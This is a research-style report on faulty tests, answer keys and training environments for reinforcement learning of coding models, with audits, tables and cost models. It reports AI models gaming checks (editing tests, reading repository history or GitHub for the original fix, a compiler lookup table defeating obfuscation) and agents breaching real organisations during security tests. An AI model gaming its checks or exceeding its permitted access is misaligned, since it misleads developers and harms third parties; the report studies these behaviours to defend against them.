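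How an audit defines a wrong answer also matters, even when both audits count attempts. DeepSWE is a set of long programming tasks whose creators wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. Yao and colleagues faulted 43.5% of its passing attempts. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the five highest-scoring models he could obtain and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

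The two audits used different attempts and different sets of models, but the behaviour they examined seems to have been much the same. Of Rajan's 1,344 patches, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference on a requirement that the instructions state. He then used two models to check whether each patch was wrong, and both flagged the same 47. A stricter review confirmed 12 of these (0.9% of all the patches), called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Most of the gap between Rajan's 0.9% and Yao and colleagues' 43.5% therefore probably comes from deciding which differences matter. Rajan calls his figure a lower bound. Yao and colleagues' figure depends on a model's reading of what each prompt requires, and no human verdicts are available to show which audit is more accurate.

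Tests can still accept wrong answers after careful human repair. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of the same type, spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. For 23 of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled from that version, his attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests.

### Kinds of gap

Some test suites check a requirement with only one value. One task in Rajan's audit concerns a web framework that mishandles a certain type of binary data. The test sends one short piece of data, so a patch that always returns that piece passes.

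Other tests omit a combination of circumstances. Yao and colleagues describe a task in which a programming language must let users copy values into a list in reverse order. The tests always copy from a separate list. One attempt copies the values one at a time, directly into the list being changed, which works for separate lists but fails when a list is copied into its own reverse. Starting from 1, 2, 3, the first step overwrites the 3 with 1, and the last step needs that 3, so the result is 1, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1. This looks like an oversight a programmer could easily make.

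A test may also measure a stand-in for what the author wants. In another of their examples, a program has to produce a smaller compressed file, and the test compares only sizes, so it accepts a file that is smaller because it is damaged. Rajan found the same weakness in a few graders for scientific tasks, one of which checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table. Most graders of this type were robust, and an attacking model failed on all 61 tasks it finished.

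In two of the NVIDIA tasks, the programmers' original repair included some work unrelated to the reported issue, and the tests covered only that work. An attempt could earn full reward without fixing the issue.

The last kind of gap appears when a checker relies on something that the attempt can change. Many of the command-line tasks that Zhong and colleagues examined have this weakness, because the checker inspects the same computer that the model controlled to decide whether the work is done. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) found the weakness in early versions of their own checkers. They now run the model's code without permission to read the expected answers or change the score.

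To close such gaps in advance, the person writing the tests has to foresee them. Yao and colleagues tested how well a model could do this on three of their five collections. When the model saw only the prompt, the existing tests and the reference solution, the extra tests it wrote caught 13.4% of the attempts that their full audit had faulted. The share rose to 72.4% when the model could also examine up to three attempts at each task and its tests were run on all the others.

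Using the full audit as the yardstick favours the second method, because the audit also worked by examining attempts. For both methods, the audit had faulted only about half of the attempts that the new tests rejected. Even so, the size of the difference supports the objection that specifying correctness depends on judging answers, since most of the gaps in these tests were found only after a model had examined particular attempts for errors.

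## Checkers that reject correct work

The median task can also produce false negatives. Suppose the tests call the function `median_value`, a name the prompt never mentions, and only one of the two correct attempts uses it. That attempt gets a weight of +2.65, while the other correct attempt gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. Training then makes a correct method less likely and an arbitrary name more likely. If neither correct attempt uses the name, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

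### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

In an appendix to *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team show several defective tasks built from old software repairs. One comes from CrossGL, a project that translates between the languages used to program graphics chips, and its whole instruction is "do-while loop".

1. The model receives the project's code and those words. A do-while loop runs its body once before testing whether to repeat it. A sensible programmer might guess that the translator can't handle such loops yet, and add support for them.
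2. The checker tests whether the translator can read do-while loops and generate code for them. A correct attempt passes these tests.
3. The checker also tests the operator `&`, which compares two whole numbers bit by bit, and `&=`, which does the same and stores the result. Neither operator appears in the instruction.
4. An attempt has to pass every test, so one that handles do-while loops perfectly scores 0, the same as one that changed nothing.

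The original programmer presumably added all three features at once and named the change after one of them. A model can pass only by adding operators that nobody asked for, which it might do if it memorized the original change during training.

In another task, from a project called Neet, the instruction refers to comments in a private Slack channel that the model can't open. The tests involve a number that grows too large for the computer's integer format, which the instruction doesn't mention. In a third task, which asks for code to delete a dataset, the expected output message contains the original programmer's typo, so a program that spells the message correctly fails. In a fourth, the instruction reports that a physics package won't load when an optional component is missing, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations, so fixing the reported fault doesn't affect the score.

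### The 138 tasks that OpenAI audited

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 tasks Rajan sampled from, in 2024 to try to remove such faults. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept those without serious problems. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

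The resulting audit, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the set. These were the tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. OpenAI divides them as follows:

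- 35.5% (about 49 tasks) had "narrow" tests, which require details of one particular implementation;
- 18.8% (about 26) had "wide" tests, which check for features that the description doesn't mention;
- 5.1% (about 7) had other faults.

One of the narrow cases involves a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs but ignores type hints, which specify the kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. If an attempt solves the problem without a function of that name, the test file stops with an import error before it checks anything.

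Some tests are too wide, meaning they check behavior that the task description doesn't mention. One task involves a function that finds every x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The only bug described is that the function misses x = 0 when p divides a. But the tests come from a repair that dealt with three separate issues, so models often fixed the one described and failed the tests for the other two.

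The 59.4% doesn't describe SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve reliably. Tests that reject most correct answers cause repeated failures, so faulty tasks are overrepresented in this group. If none of the other 362 tasks were faulty, the share for the whole set would be 16.4%. The true share could be higher, since some of those tasks may have tests that accept the kind of solution o3 usually writes but reject a different, equally correct one.

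When tests check for unstated requirements, a model may also pass by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had information from Django's release notes and linked the parameter to a particular version. Using such a test as a reward would reinforce this kind of recall.

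### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the page that introduced the set, people had verified each task and added enough context to make it solvable. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

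This time an automated filter examined all 731 tasks, together with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 twice. In one review, AI agents with access to each project's code investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the full set). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and together they judged 249 broken (34.1%). The company's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Unlike the 59.4%, it refers to the whole public set, although the 445 tasks that passed the filter had no closer review.

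Not all of these faults cause a checker to reject correct work. For 9.4% of the set, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, which lets incomplete repairs pass. The agents' review put this share at 4.1%. Without these tasks, the faulty share is 24.7% by the engineers' count and 23.3% by the agents', and the remaining faults are overly strict tests, prompts that left out requirements and misleading prompts. A separate audit of the whole set, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable, some because the tests require the exact class names the original programmer chose.

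Models can sometimes pass a broken task. The best pass rate on the public set had already reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of those through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

OpenAI attributes the faults to the source of the tasks. Programmers write issues and repairs for each other, often over long exchanges, and they write tests to confirm one specific change, not to recognise every correct way of making it.

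### What it took to repair the set

The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. They count each task once, under its main defect.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading setup or environment decides the score | 228 | 19 | fails correct work |
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 | fails correct work |
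| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | fails correct work |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | makes the task too easy |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | passes incomplete work |
| Other | 15 | 6 | – |

By this classification, 403 of the 480 defects (84%) were of a kind that fails correct work. Most of the repairs in the first row changed grading files, for example to stop a script from running a project's whole test suite when only a few tests mattered. Some of the faults they fixed may never have changed a score.

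The 404 engineer-hours cover only part of this work. They are the time 23 contracted engineers spent ruling on 200 tasks flagged by two late audits, about two hours per task. They appear to leave out an earlier round, in which engineers revised many of the 387 tasks that an automated audit had flagged, and a final review that edited 340 more.

One of the two late audits compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, and flagged 161 tasks. In the other, four AI systems attempted every task, and a model examined each failure to determine whether the system or the task was at fault, which flagged 39 more. Dan and colleagues explain that some defects appear only when a capable system writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. This again supports the objection that specifying correctness depends on judging answers.

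If a test checked a behaviour that the reference solution adds, the engineers required the instruction to state that behaviour, but not how the reference achieves it. They did not loosen tests to fit an instruction, because that would change what the benchmark measures.

In one task, a program lists the applications installed on a Mac. If it can't read an application's name, it has to use the name of the application's folder. For a folder called Sample.app, two systems reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the original programmer had removed the ending without mentioning it in the instruction. No system had ever solved the task. After the engineers added this requirement to the instruction, all five systems in the comparison solved it.

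Some faults can't be fixed this way. If a test checks a detail of how the reference solution happens to be written, it rejects correct work unless the instruction mentions that detail. But mentioning it would give away the solution and make the task trivial, so the engineers discarded those tasks.

Before releasing a repaired instruction, the maintainers gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the repair only if that engineer's own implementation passed the hidden tests. At least one AI system now solves each of the 642 remaining tasks, but their tests could still reject other correct solutions.

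### Wrong answer keys

An answer key avoids most of these problems, because a number has no function names or error messages to match. But the key can be wrong, and then the checker rejects correct answers and accepts incorrect ones. If the correct answer is 8 and the key says 7, every attempt that reaches 8 scores 0, and one that reaches 7 by mistake gets full reward.

Expert authorship doesn't prevent this. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI and other experts checked. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected set on 12 June. The update, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors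 in 42% of the problems.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 42.7% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38.0% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42.0% |

An error in the stored answer or in the wording of the question means the key does not match what the question asks. The news site Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. That suggests the faulty problems had lowered all the models' scores to a similar extent.

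The difficulty that makes such problems useful also makes their answers hard to check. An author or reviewer can confirm the answer to a school-level question in a minute. When a problem takes days to solve, reviewers seldom have time to solve it independently, so the answer key depends largely on one person's work.

Answer keys generated by a program can also be wrong. *RuleArena Tax*, a set of tax calculations, instructs the model that one line of the form must not fall below zero. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces some of the wrong keys in this set to the program that generated them, which left out the limit. For example, if a taxpayer owes 900 dollars and has credits of 1,200, that line should be 0 under the instructions, but the program carries −300 into the total. Adding the limit changed 27 of the 300 keys.

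*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit in which experts examined 152 apparent failures by leading models on three sets of problems. They attributed 148 to errors in the benchmark or its grader and four to the models. On the two sets that use fixed rules to compare a model's answer with the key, the grader was the main source of error. On the third, where a model helps with the grading, most of the errors were in the benchmark itself.

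### Why a zero pass rate says little about difficulty

Like OpenAI's 138 tasks, the physics cases come from an audit that concentrated on failures, and broken tasks are more common among failures than in the full set. If 30 of 100 tasks are broken so that no attempt can pass, and 14 of the 70 sound tasks are too hard for the model, it never passes 44 tasks, and 30 of those (68%) are broken. If only five sound tasks are too hard for a better model, it never passes 35, and 86% of those are broken. The number of broken tasks is the same, but a developer has less reason to attribute the better model's zero pass rate on a task to difficulty.

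The Qwen Team looked for this pattern in real tasks using their automated judge, a model that can open a project's files, run commands and read the tests. It assesses clarity and agreement separately. A task is clear if the instruction and the project's files tell a programmer enough to attempt it. Agreement fails if the tests are stricter than the instruction, more lenient, or about something else. The do-while task fails on clarity, and the misspelled message fails on agreement.

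Measured against human labels, the judge did better on clarity than on agreement. In the version that saw worked examples and the reference repair, every task it called clear was clear according to the annotators, and it recognised 83% of the clear tasks. For agreement, 76% of the tasks it passed as matching did match by the annotators' standard, and it recognised 87% of the matching tasks. The Qwen Team explain that agreement is harder to assess because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests exercise, and mismatches are often subtle.

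They then had an internal version of their Qwen3-Turbo attempt each task in SWE-ReBench, a public collection, several times, and grouped the tasks by pass rate. The tasks it never solved included a much larger share of low-quality ones, while high-quality tasks made up most of the groups with high pass rates. A developer who keeps unsolved tasks because they look challenging will therefore keep many of the broken ones. Discarding every unsolved task would remove these, but also the sound tasks that the model hasn't yet learned to solve.

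The team used reinforcement learning to train a model on tasks the judge had approved and compared it with training without the filter. They report better results with the filter on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The evidence is training curves for one of their own models. Because the filter removes tests that are too lenient as well as tests that are too strict, it's unclear from this experiment how much of the gain came from no longer penalising correct work. The SWE-bench Pro result also comes from the original version of that benchmark, where the later audits found that the same defects were widespread.

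## Errors in the design of the training environment

A flaw in the environment can teach the wrong behaviour even when a task's instruction and tests agree. Suppose the builder of the median task forgot to delete a finished `median` function from its folder. In eight attempts, the model works out a correct function twice, copies the finished one three times and gets it wrong three times. The checker rightly accepts the five correct functions, and each gets a weight of +0.77, so three-fifths of the positive weight goes to copying. The model learns to search for finished solutions, which won't exist when a user asks for something new.

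A checker error concerns which results pass, while an environment error concerns what the model can see and do while it works and what its actions cause. The environment may contain the answer, distort the score, or behave differently from the real system.

### Answers within the model's reach

Bug-fixing tasks leak answers easily because of how developers build them. A project's repository stores its current files and each saved change, called a commit. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers usually copy the whole repository and reset the files to the commit just before the repair. This restores the bug, but the copy may still hold later commits, including the repair, and a model that can run commands can read them.

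*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a system that automates decisions about training. In an early environment with this fault, a model appeared to score 48.80 on its validation tasks, but it scored 31.04 after the developers removed access to the history. Anyone who looked only at scores would have kept the first result as a large improvement. Finished code can also survive outside the history. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models recovered functions from leftover copies of the project in other folders, much as in the median example.

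Open network access has the same effect, because the repaired project is usually public. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model across 147 environments and audited its attempts every one to three days. After they removed the later commits from one collection of bug-fixing tasks, 24 of 66 attempts fetched the project or its repair from GitHub instead. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers couldn't always cut off the network, because some tasks have to download other software during set-up, so they wrote rules for which sites and pages an attempt may reach.

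Most of the leaks were more mundane. Sixty environments gave the model some form of the reference answer, usually in the messages it received while working. In one collection, the model received the name and result of each hidden test after every failed attempt. The environments now report only whether the attempt was correct, its score and the number of tests passed.

### Scores that the environment distorts

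If a model can edit test files and the checker runs the edited versions, the model can pass by weakening a test. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that models edited test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4% when no defences were in place. An edit doesn't prove that the model was cheating, since programmers routinely add tests for the bug they are fixing. The researchers therefore withhold the scoring tests until the model has finished, and undo any changes it made to test files.

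Some environments produce a score that doesn't depend on the model's work. Du and colleagues found that in 2.5% of cases, the scoring procedure applied the reference solution before running the tests. Every attempt at such a task passes, so the model learns nothing from it.

A breakdown can do more harm if the environment scores it as a wrong answer. Zarov and colleagues point out that such false zeros tend to follow particular kinds of behaviour and so push training in a consistent direction. For example, if a memory limit stops every attempt that runs a project's whole test suite, the model will learn to test its work less thoroughly. One remedy, which Du and colleagues use, is to give no weight in training to attempts that end in a technical failure.

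### Simulated systems that differ from real ones

Developers often teach models to use websites by training them on simulated copies. *Fara-1.5* (2026) explains that live sites are unsuitable for tasks that require a login, change stored data or can't be undone. In a simulation, the model can attempt such a task many times, because the developers reset the database after each attempt.

The copy may be faulty, however. A researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that many people use a model to generate a website that is too buggy for training, while careful replicas of complex products can cost around $300,000. A broken button can make a task impossible. If the copy skips a step the real site requires, like the simulated shop that paid every refund immediately, a model trained on it scores well but fails in real use.

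Impossible tasks can be common. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 simulated websites and found that 48.6% of the tasks on them were feasible. Automatic checking and repair raised this to 94.8%, and models trained on the repaired sites did better on existing web benchmarks.

A feasible task may still be unrealistic. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays because tidier simulations leave them out. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a coding model that rebuilds real sites from screenshots, and reports that the copies aren't identical to the originals. Screenshots show what a page looks like but rarely the rules behind it, such as which refunds need a manager's approval, so someone who knows the real system has to supply those rules.

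### What a model did in a cleaned environment

The Qwen Team looked at what models do after developers close the obvious leaks. It had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then checked a model's training attempts, including the commands the model ran and the files it opened, for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Overall, 59.99% of the attempts passed.

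| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Difference from overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history for the repair | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Changing tests or their expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Changing the settings or tools that run the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
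| Choosing changes by guessing how the checker works | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Looking up information about the repair elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |

The Qwen Team conclude that the clean-up reduced the reward for exploiting weaknesses in the environment, but not for actively looking for a solution. The table supports this only loosely because it doesn't control for task difficulty. A model may be more likely to tamper with tests when it is stuck, which would lower the pass rate even if tampering sometimes works. All the correlations are weak, and some of the behaviour may be innocent, since programmers often read a project's history.

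Only about 5% of the passing attempts succeeded by retrieving a finished solution. But training rewards those attempts as much as any other pass, so a shortcut that usually works can become more common.

### Monitoring how the model works

To discourage the remaining shortcuts, the Qwen Team used a monitor during training. It compared the record of each attempt with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the web page of the original repair, and reduced the reward if it found a match. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer read a sample of attempts, giving priority to those that passed or triggered the monitor. The team added new shortcuts to the list if they kept appearing.

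The study used three test sets to compare models trained with and without the monitor. A solution counts as hacked if it passes the tests but triggers the monitor, and as clean if it passes without triggering it.

| Test set | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, with monitor | Clean, no monitor | Clean, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% | 0.70% | 36.49% | 64.98% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% | 0.84% | 50.73% | 66.33% |
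| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% | 0.13% | 33.43% | 50.27% |
| Average | 28.57% | 0.56% | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The average pass rate, counting both hacked and clean solutions, fell from 68.79% without the monitor to 61.09% with it. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, even though it produced far fewer clean solutions.

The introduction to *The Verification Horizon* credits these results to the monitor and the quality judge, which filters out tasks whose instructions and tests don't match. But the comparison changes only the monitor, so it doesn't show what the judge contributed. The monitor also defines "clean", so a model trained to avoid triggering it would score well whether it had stopped taking shortcuts or had found ones the monitor misses. The repeated reviews make the second less likely, but the team report no independent count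 of the remaining shortcuts.

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) argues against penalising flagged attempts at all, because penalties leave the weakness in the environment and the detector makes mistakes. If it misses a shortcut, the attempt still earns full reward, so training favours shortcuts that look like routine engineering. If it flags honest work, a valid solution scores zero. The paper instead proposes repairing the environment so that the shortcut no longer earns reward.

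Repairing a known leak is better than monitoring for its use, because a model can't exploit a commit that is no longer there, however well it disguises its search. But developers first have to find the leak, and some tasks need network access that can also lead to a solution. In those cases, monitoring can limit the damage and help developers find what to repair next.

### Why stronger models find more openings

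A leak affects training only if the model finds it. An environment can therefore look secure because the models tried in it so far were too weak to exploit it. Similarly, Rajan's stronger attacker found more hackable tasks with the same tests.

The amount of training matters too. If a model tries a particular shortcut once in 10,000 attempts, a developer who reads a few hundred will probably never see it. Over 5.3 million attempts, the scale of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the shortcut would occur about 530 times. If it succeeds on a question where the other 15 attempts fail, that attempt gets a weight of +3.87, and the model becomes more likely to use the shortcut again.

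Zarov and colleagues describe a defence that failed in this way. The task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The environment contained the test programs and an existing compiler that the set-up needed. The checker renamed variables and changed the spacing in the test programs to catch attempts that only stored the right outputs. One attempt used the existing compiler to produce the outputs, then stored them in a table that ignored variable names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

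A weaker model would probably not have built such a table, and the defence would have seemed adequate. Deeper changes, such as adding redundant parentheses, made the table miss 98.6% of the programs. The researchers think the only complete solution is to use new test programs for each check.

Developers first discovered many of their environments' faults by examining models' attempts rather than by reading the environments' code. As with tests, they had to judge what models did in an environment to specify it correctly. Some developers try to find these faults before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that searches prepared environments for leaks. The developers repair what it finds and run it again. As in Rajan's audit, the result depends on how strong the attacking model is.

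Design errors can also have effects outside training. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security evaluation that month. Both incidents occurred during tests rather than training, but a training environment that fails to contain a model could have similar consequences.

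### Checkers that treat submitted code as hostile

*Multi-step SWE*, by Zeng and colleagues, presents a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, each divided into 5 to 15 steps that build on the model's own earlier code. They designed their checkers on the assumption that the submitted code may be adversarial. This assumption makes sense even if the model intends no harm, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including things a dishonest programmer would do.

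The checker for each step works on a copy of the model's files in a separate container, an isolated part of a computer.

1. It ignores any finished program the model left behind and builds a new one from the source code.
2. It runs that program under an account that can't read the expected answers or change the score.
3. It stops all the model's processes before calculating the reward, so that none of them can interfere.
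4. It gives 0 if the build fails, if fewer tests run than expected, or if scoring takes too long. Preventing tests from running therefore earns nothing.

Other measures guard against programs that pass the tests without doing the work. Many public test suites have published answers, so checkers for tasks that use them also run modified versions whose answers the model has never seen. To catch models that rely on existing software, the checkers scan the files for foreign programs and watch whether the submitted code passes its work to another process. Each step also includes tests that the previous step's code fails, so a model gets no reward for leaving its code unchanged. Without such a safeguard, a task can reward a program that does almost nothing. In one of the environments that Zarov and colleagues audited, printing "error" for every input received 75% of the best honest score.

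During development, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own checkers. In one task, a model has to speed up encryption code. A submission that stored its outputs and returned them for repeated inputs appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The checker now changes the input for each speed measurement. In another task, a submission passed by running a hidden copy of the official program it was supposed to rewrite, so the checkers now search compressed files too. The team tested each new defence against the attack that had prompted it and against the reference solutions.

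These trials show that a defence stops a known attack and accepts at least one correct solution, but it could still reject other correct solutions. In 23 of their environments, Zarov and colleagues had to repair defences that blocked honest programs or faults that hid results. They recommend measuring how defences perform on real attempts, and treating warnings from a running program as information, not as a reason to give a score of zero.

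## What one written check saves and what one error in it costs

Writing a careful checker takes skilled people hours per task. Developers accept this because they do the work once, and a computer can then score any number of attempts. But an error in the checker affects every attempt it scores.

### The break-even number of attempts

Suppose an engineer who charges $100 an hour spends ten hours writing a checker that costs almost nothing to run, while a reviewer who charges $40 an hour takes three minutes to judge each answer. The checker costs $1,000 and each judgment costs $2, so the checker becomes cheaper after 500 answers. In general, if a checker costs F to write and r per run, and a judgment costs c, the checker breaks even after F / (c − r) answers.

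| Hypothetical task | Writing the checker | Running it once | One judgment | Break-even attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, scored by tests | $1,000 | $0 | $2 | 500 |
| Short answer, scored by a model with a rubric | $1,000 | $0.50 | $2 | 667 |
| Long answer, half an hour to judge | $1,000 | $0 | $20 | 50 |
| Long answer, harder to specify | $10,000 | $0 | $20 | 500 |

Longer answers cost more to judge, which favours the checker, but the advantage disappears if the checker becomes more expensive in the same proportion.

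Training easily reaches these numbers. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned up to 128 attempts at a time, and at that rate a model has made 512 by the fourth time it is given a task. One program can also serve many tasks. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic questions that a program generates together with their answers. Each run used 32,000 questions with four attempts at each. At $2 a judgment, reviewing those attempts would have cost $256,000.

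This comparison overstates the checker's advantage, because RLHF doesn't need a judgment for every attempt either. The reward model learns from a limited number of judgments and scores the remaining attempts. If 10,000 judgments at $2 each produced a reward model that could score 1,000 tasks, the cost would be $20 per task, far less than writing 1,000 checkers. The stronger argument for checkers is that a reward model becomes unreliable as training goes on, which is why DeepSeek didn't use one for its reasoning tasks.

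### What a task costs in practice

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Two founders said separately that exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive licence. If judging one attempt costs $2, a task at the usual prices breaks even after 100 to 1,000 attempts.

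The computing used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, and note that a cheap, poor task may waste that money. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of tasks sold at $200 are broken, the share OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro. If a broken task uses as much computing as a good one, each working task costs ($200 + $2,400) / 0.7, or $3,714. A supplier whose tasks all worked could charge $1,314 apiece and cost the developer the same. This calculation assumes that a broken task does no harm beyond the wasted money, so a task that teaches the model something wrong would cost more.

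A checker's mistakes are also easier to correct. If reviewers share a mistaken idea of what a good answer is, the mistake affects thousands of verdicts, and someone has to collect new ones. A faulty test needs one edit, which applies to every later attempt. Zhang found that a few tasks account for most of the wrongly rewarded attempts in his data. Repairing the tests of the worst 18 tasks out of 250 would remove about half of those attempts, although in some of these tasks the fault lay in the stricter tests he used for comparison. A repair doesn't undo training that has already happened, so its timing matters too.

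### Random errors and persistent errors

Suppose a model answers a task with the right program A half the time and the wrong program B half the time. A scorer that makes random errors 10% of the time gives A an average reward of 0.9 and B an average reward of 0.1. A checker that always accepts B gives both programs a reward of 1.

In a simple model of training, the log of the ratio of the two programs' probabilities grows at a rate equal to the difference in their average rewards. The table shows how long A takes to become 99 times as likely as B, relative to the time it takes with an error-free scorer.

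| Scorer | Average reward for A | Average reward for B | Difference | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% random errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 30% random errors | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 50% random errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | never |
| Always accepts B | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

Random checker errors at rates below 50% slow training but don't change its final result. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a general version of this rule from a similarly simplified model. It defines J as the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out, and checker errors mainly affect how long that takes. If J is below 0, wrong answers take over.

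The persistent error does lasting damage even when it is rare. Suppose the model starts with 20% of its attempts at A, 5% at B and 75% at other wrong programs, all of which the checker rejects. The checker errs on 5% of attempts, and J is 0.94. Training removes the other wrong programs, but the ratio of A to B stays at four to one because the checker accepts both. The model ends with 80% A and 20% B, so every attempt passes but one in five is wrong. J has fallen to 0 because B is the only wrong program left. More training doesn't help, since every attempt now gets the same score.

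The training record doesn't reveal the problem either, because it shows A and B as equal passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the observations available during training are, in general, not enough to detect accepted errors, or to guarantee reducing them without also losing correct answers. The paper's remedy is to add feedback from audits, which again means judging whether particular answers are correct. In its experiments, auditing only some of the attempts was enough to reduce accepted errors and raise correctness.

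### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to train on an imperfect reward, or proxy. A policy is a rule for how to act in each situation, and a proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

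One of their examples is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room equally. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, it scores higher for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the reward covers both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than one the owner prefers.

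The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set (some policy together with all small variations of its probabilities), such as the set of all policies that choose partly by chance. On such a set, any unhackable pair of rewards must rank all the policies in the same order, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same score. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

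The result for a finite set of policies is more hopeful. Some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, provided that the policies don't all lie on one line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs this condition.

Suppose program A is correct, B is wrong but passes the checker, and C is wrong and fails. The checker scores A and B equally and C lower, while the true reward ranks A above B and C, which are equally worthless. If a model must always give the same program, these two rankings never contradict each other, so the checker's score is an unhackable proxy for the true reward. But a language model chooses tokens partly by chance, so it can give a mixture of programs. A model that gives A and C equally often is right 50% of the time and passes 50% of the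 time. One that gives A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time is right less often but always passes, which makes the proxy hackable.

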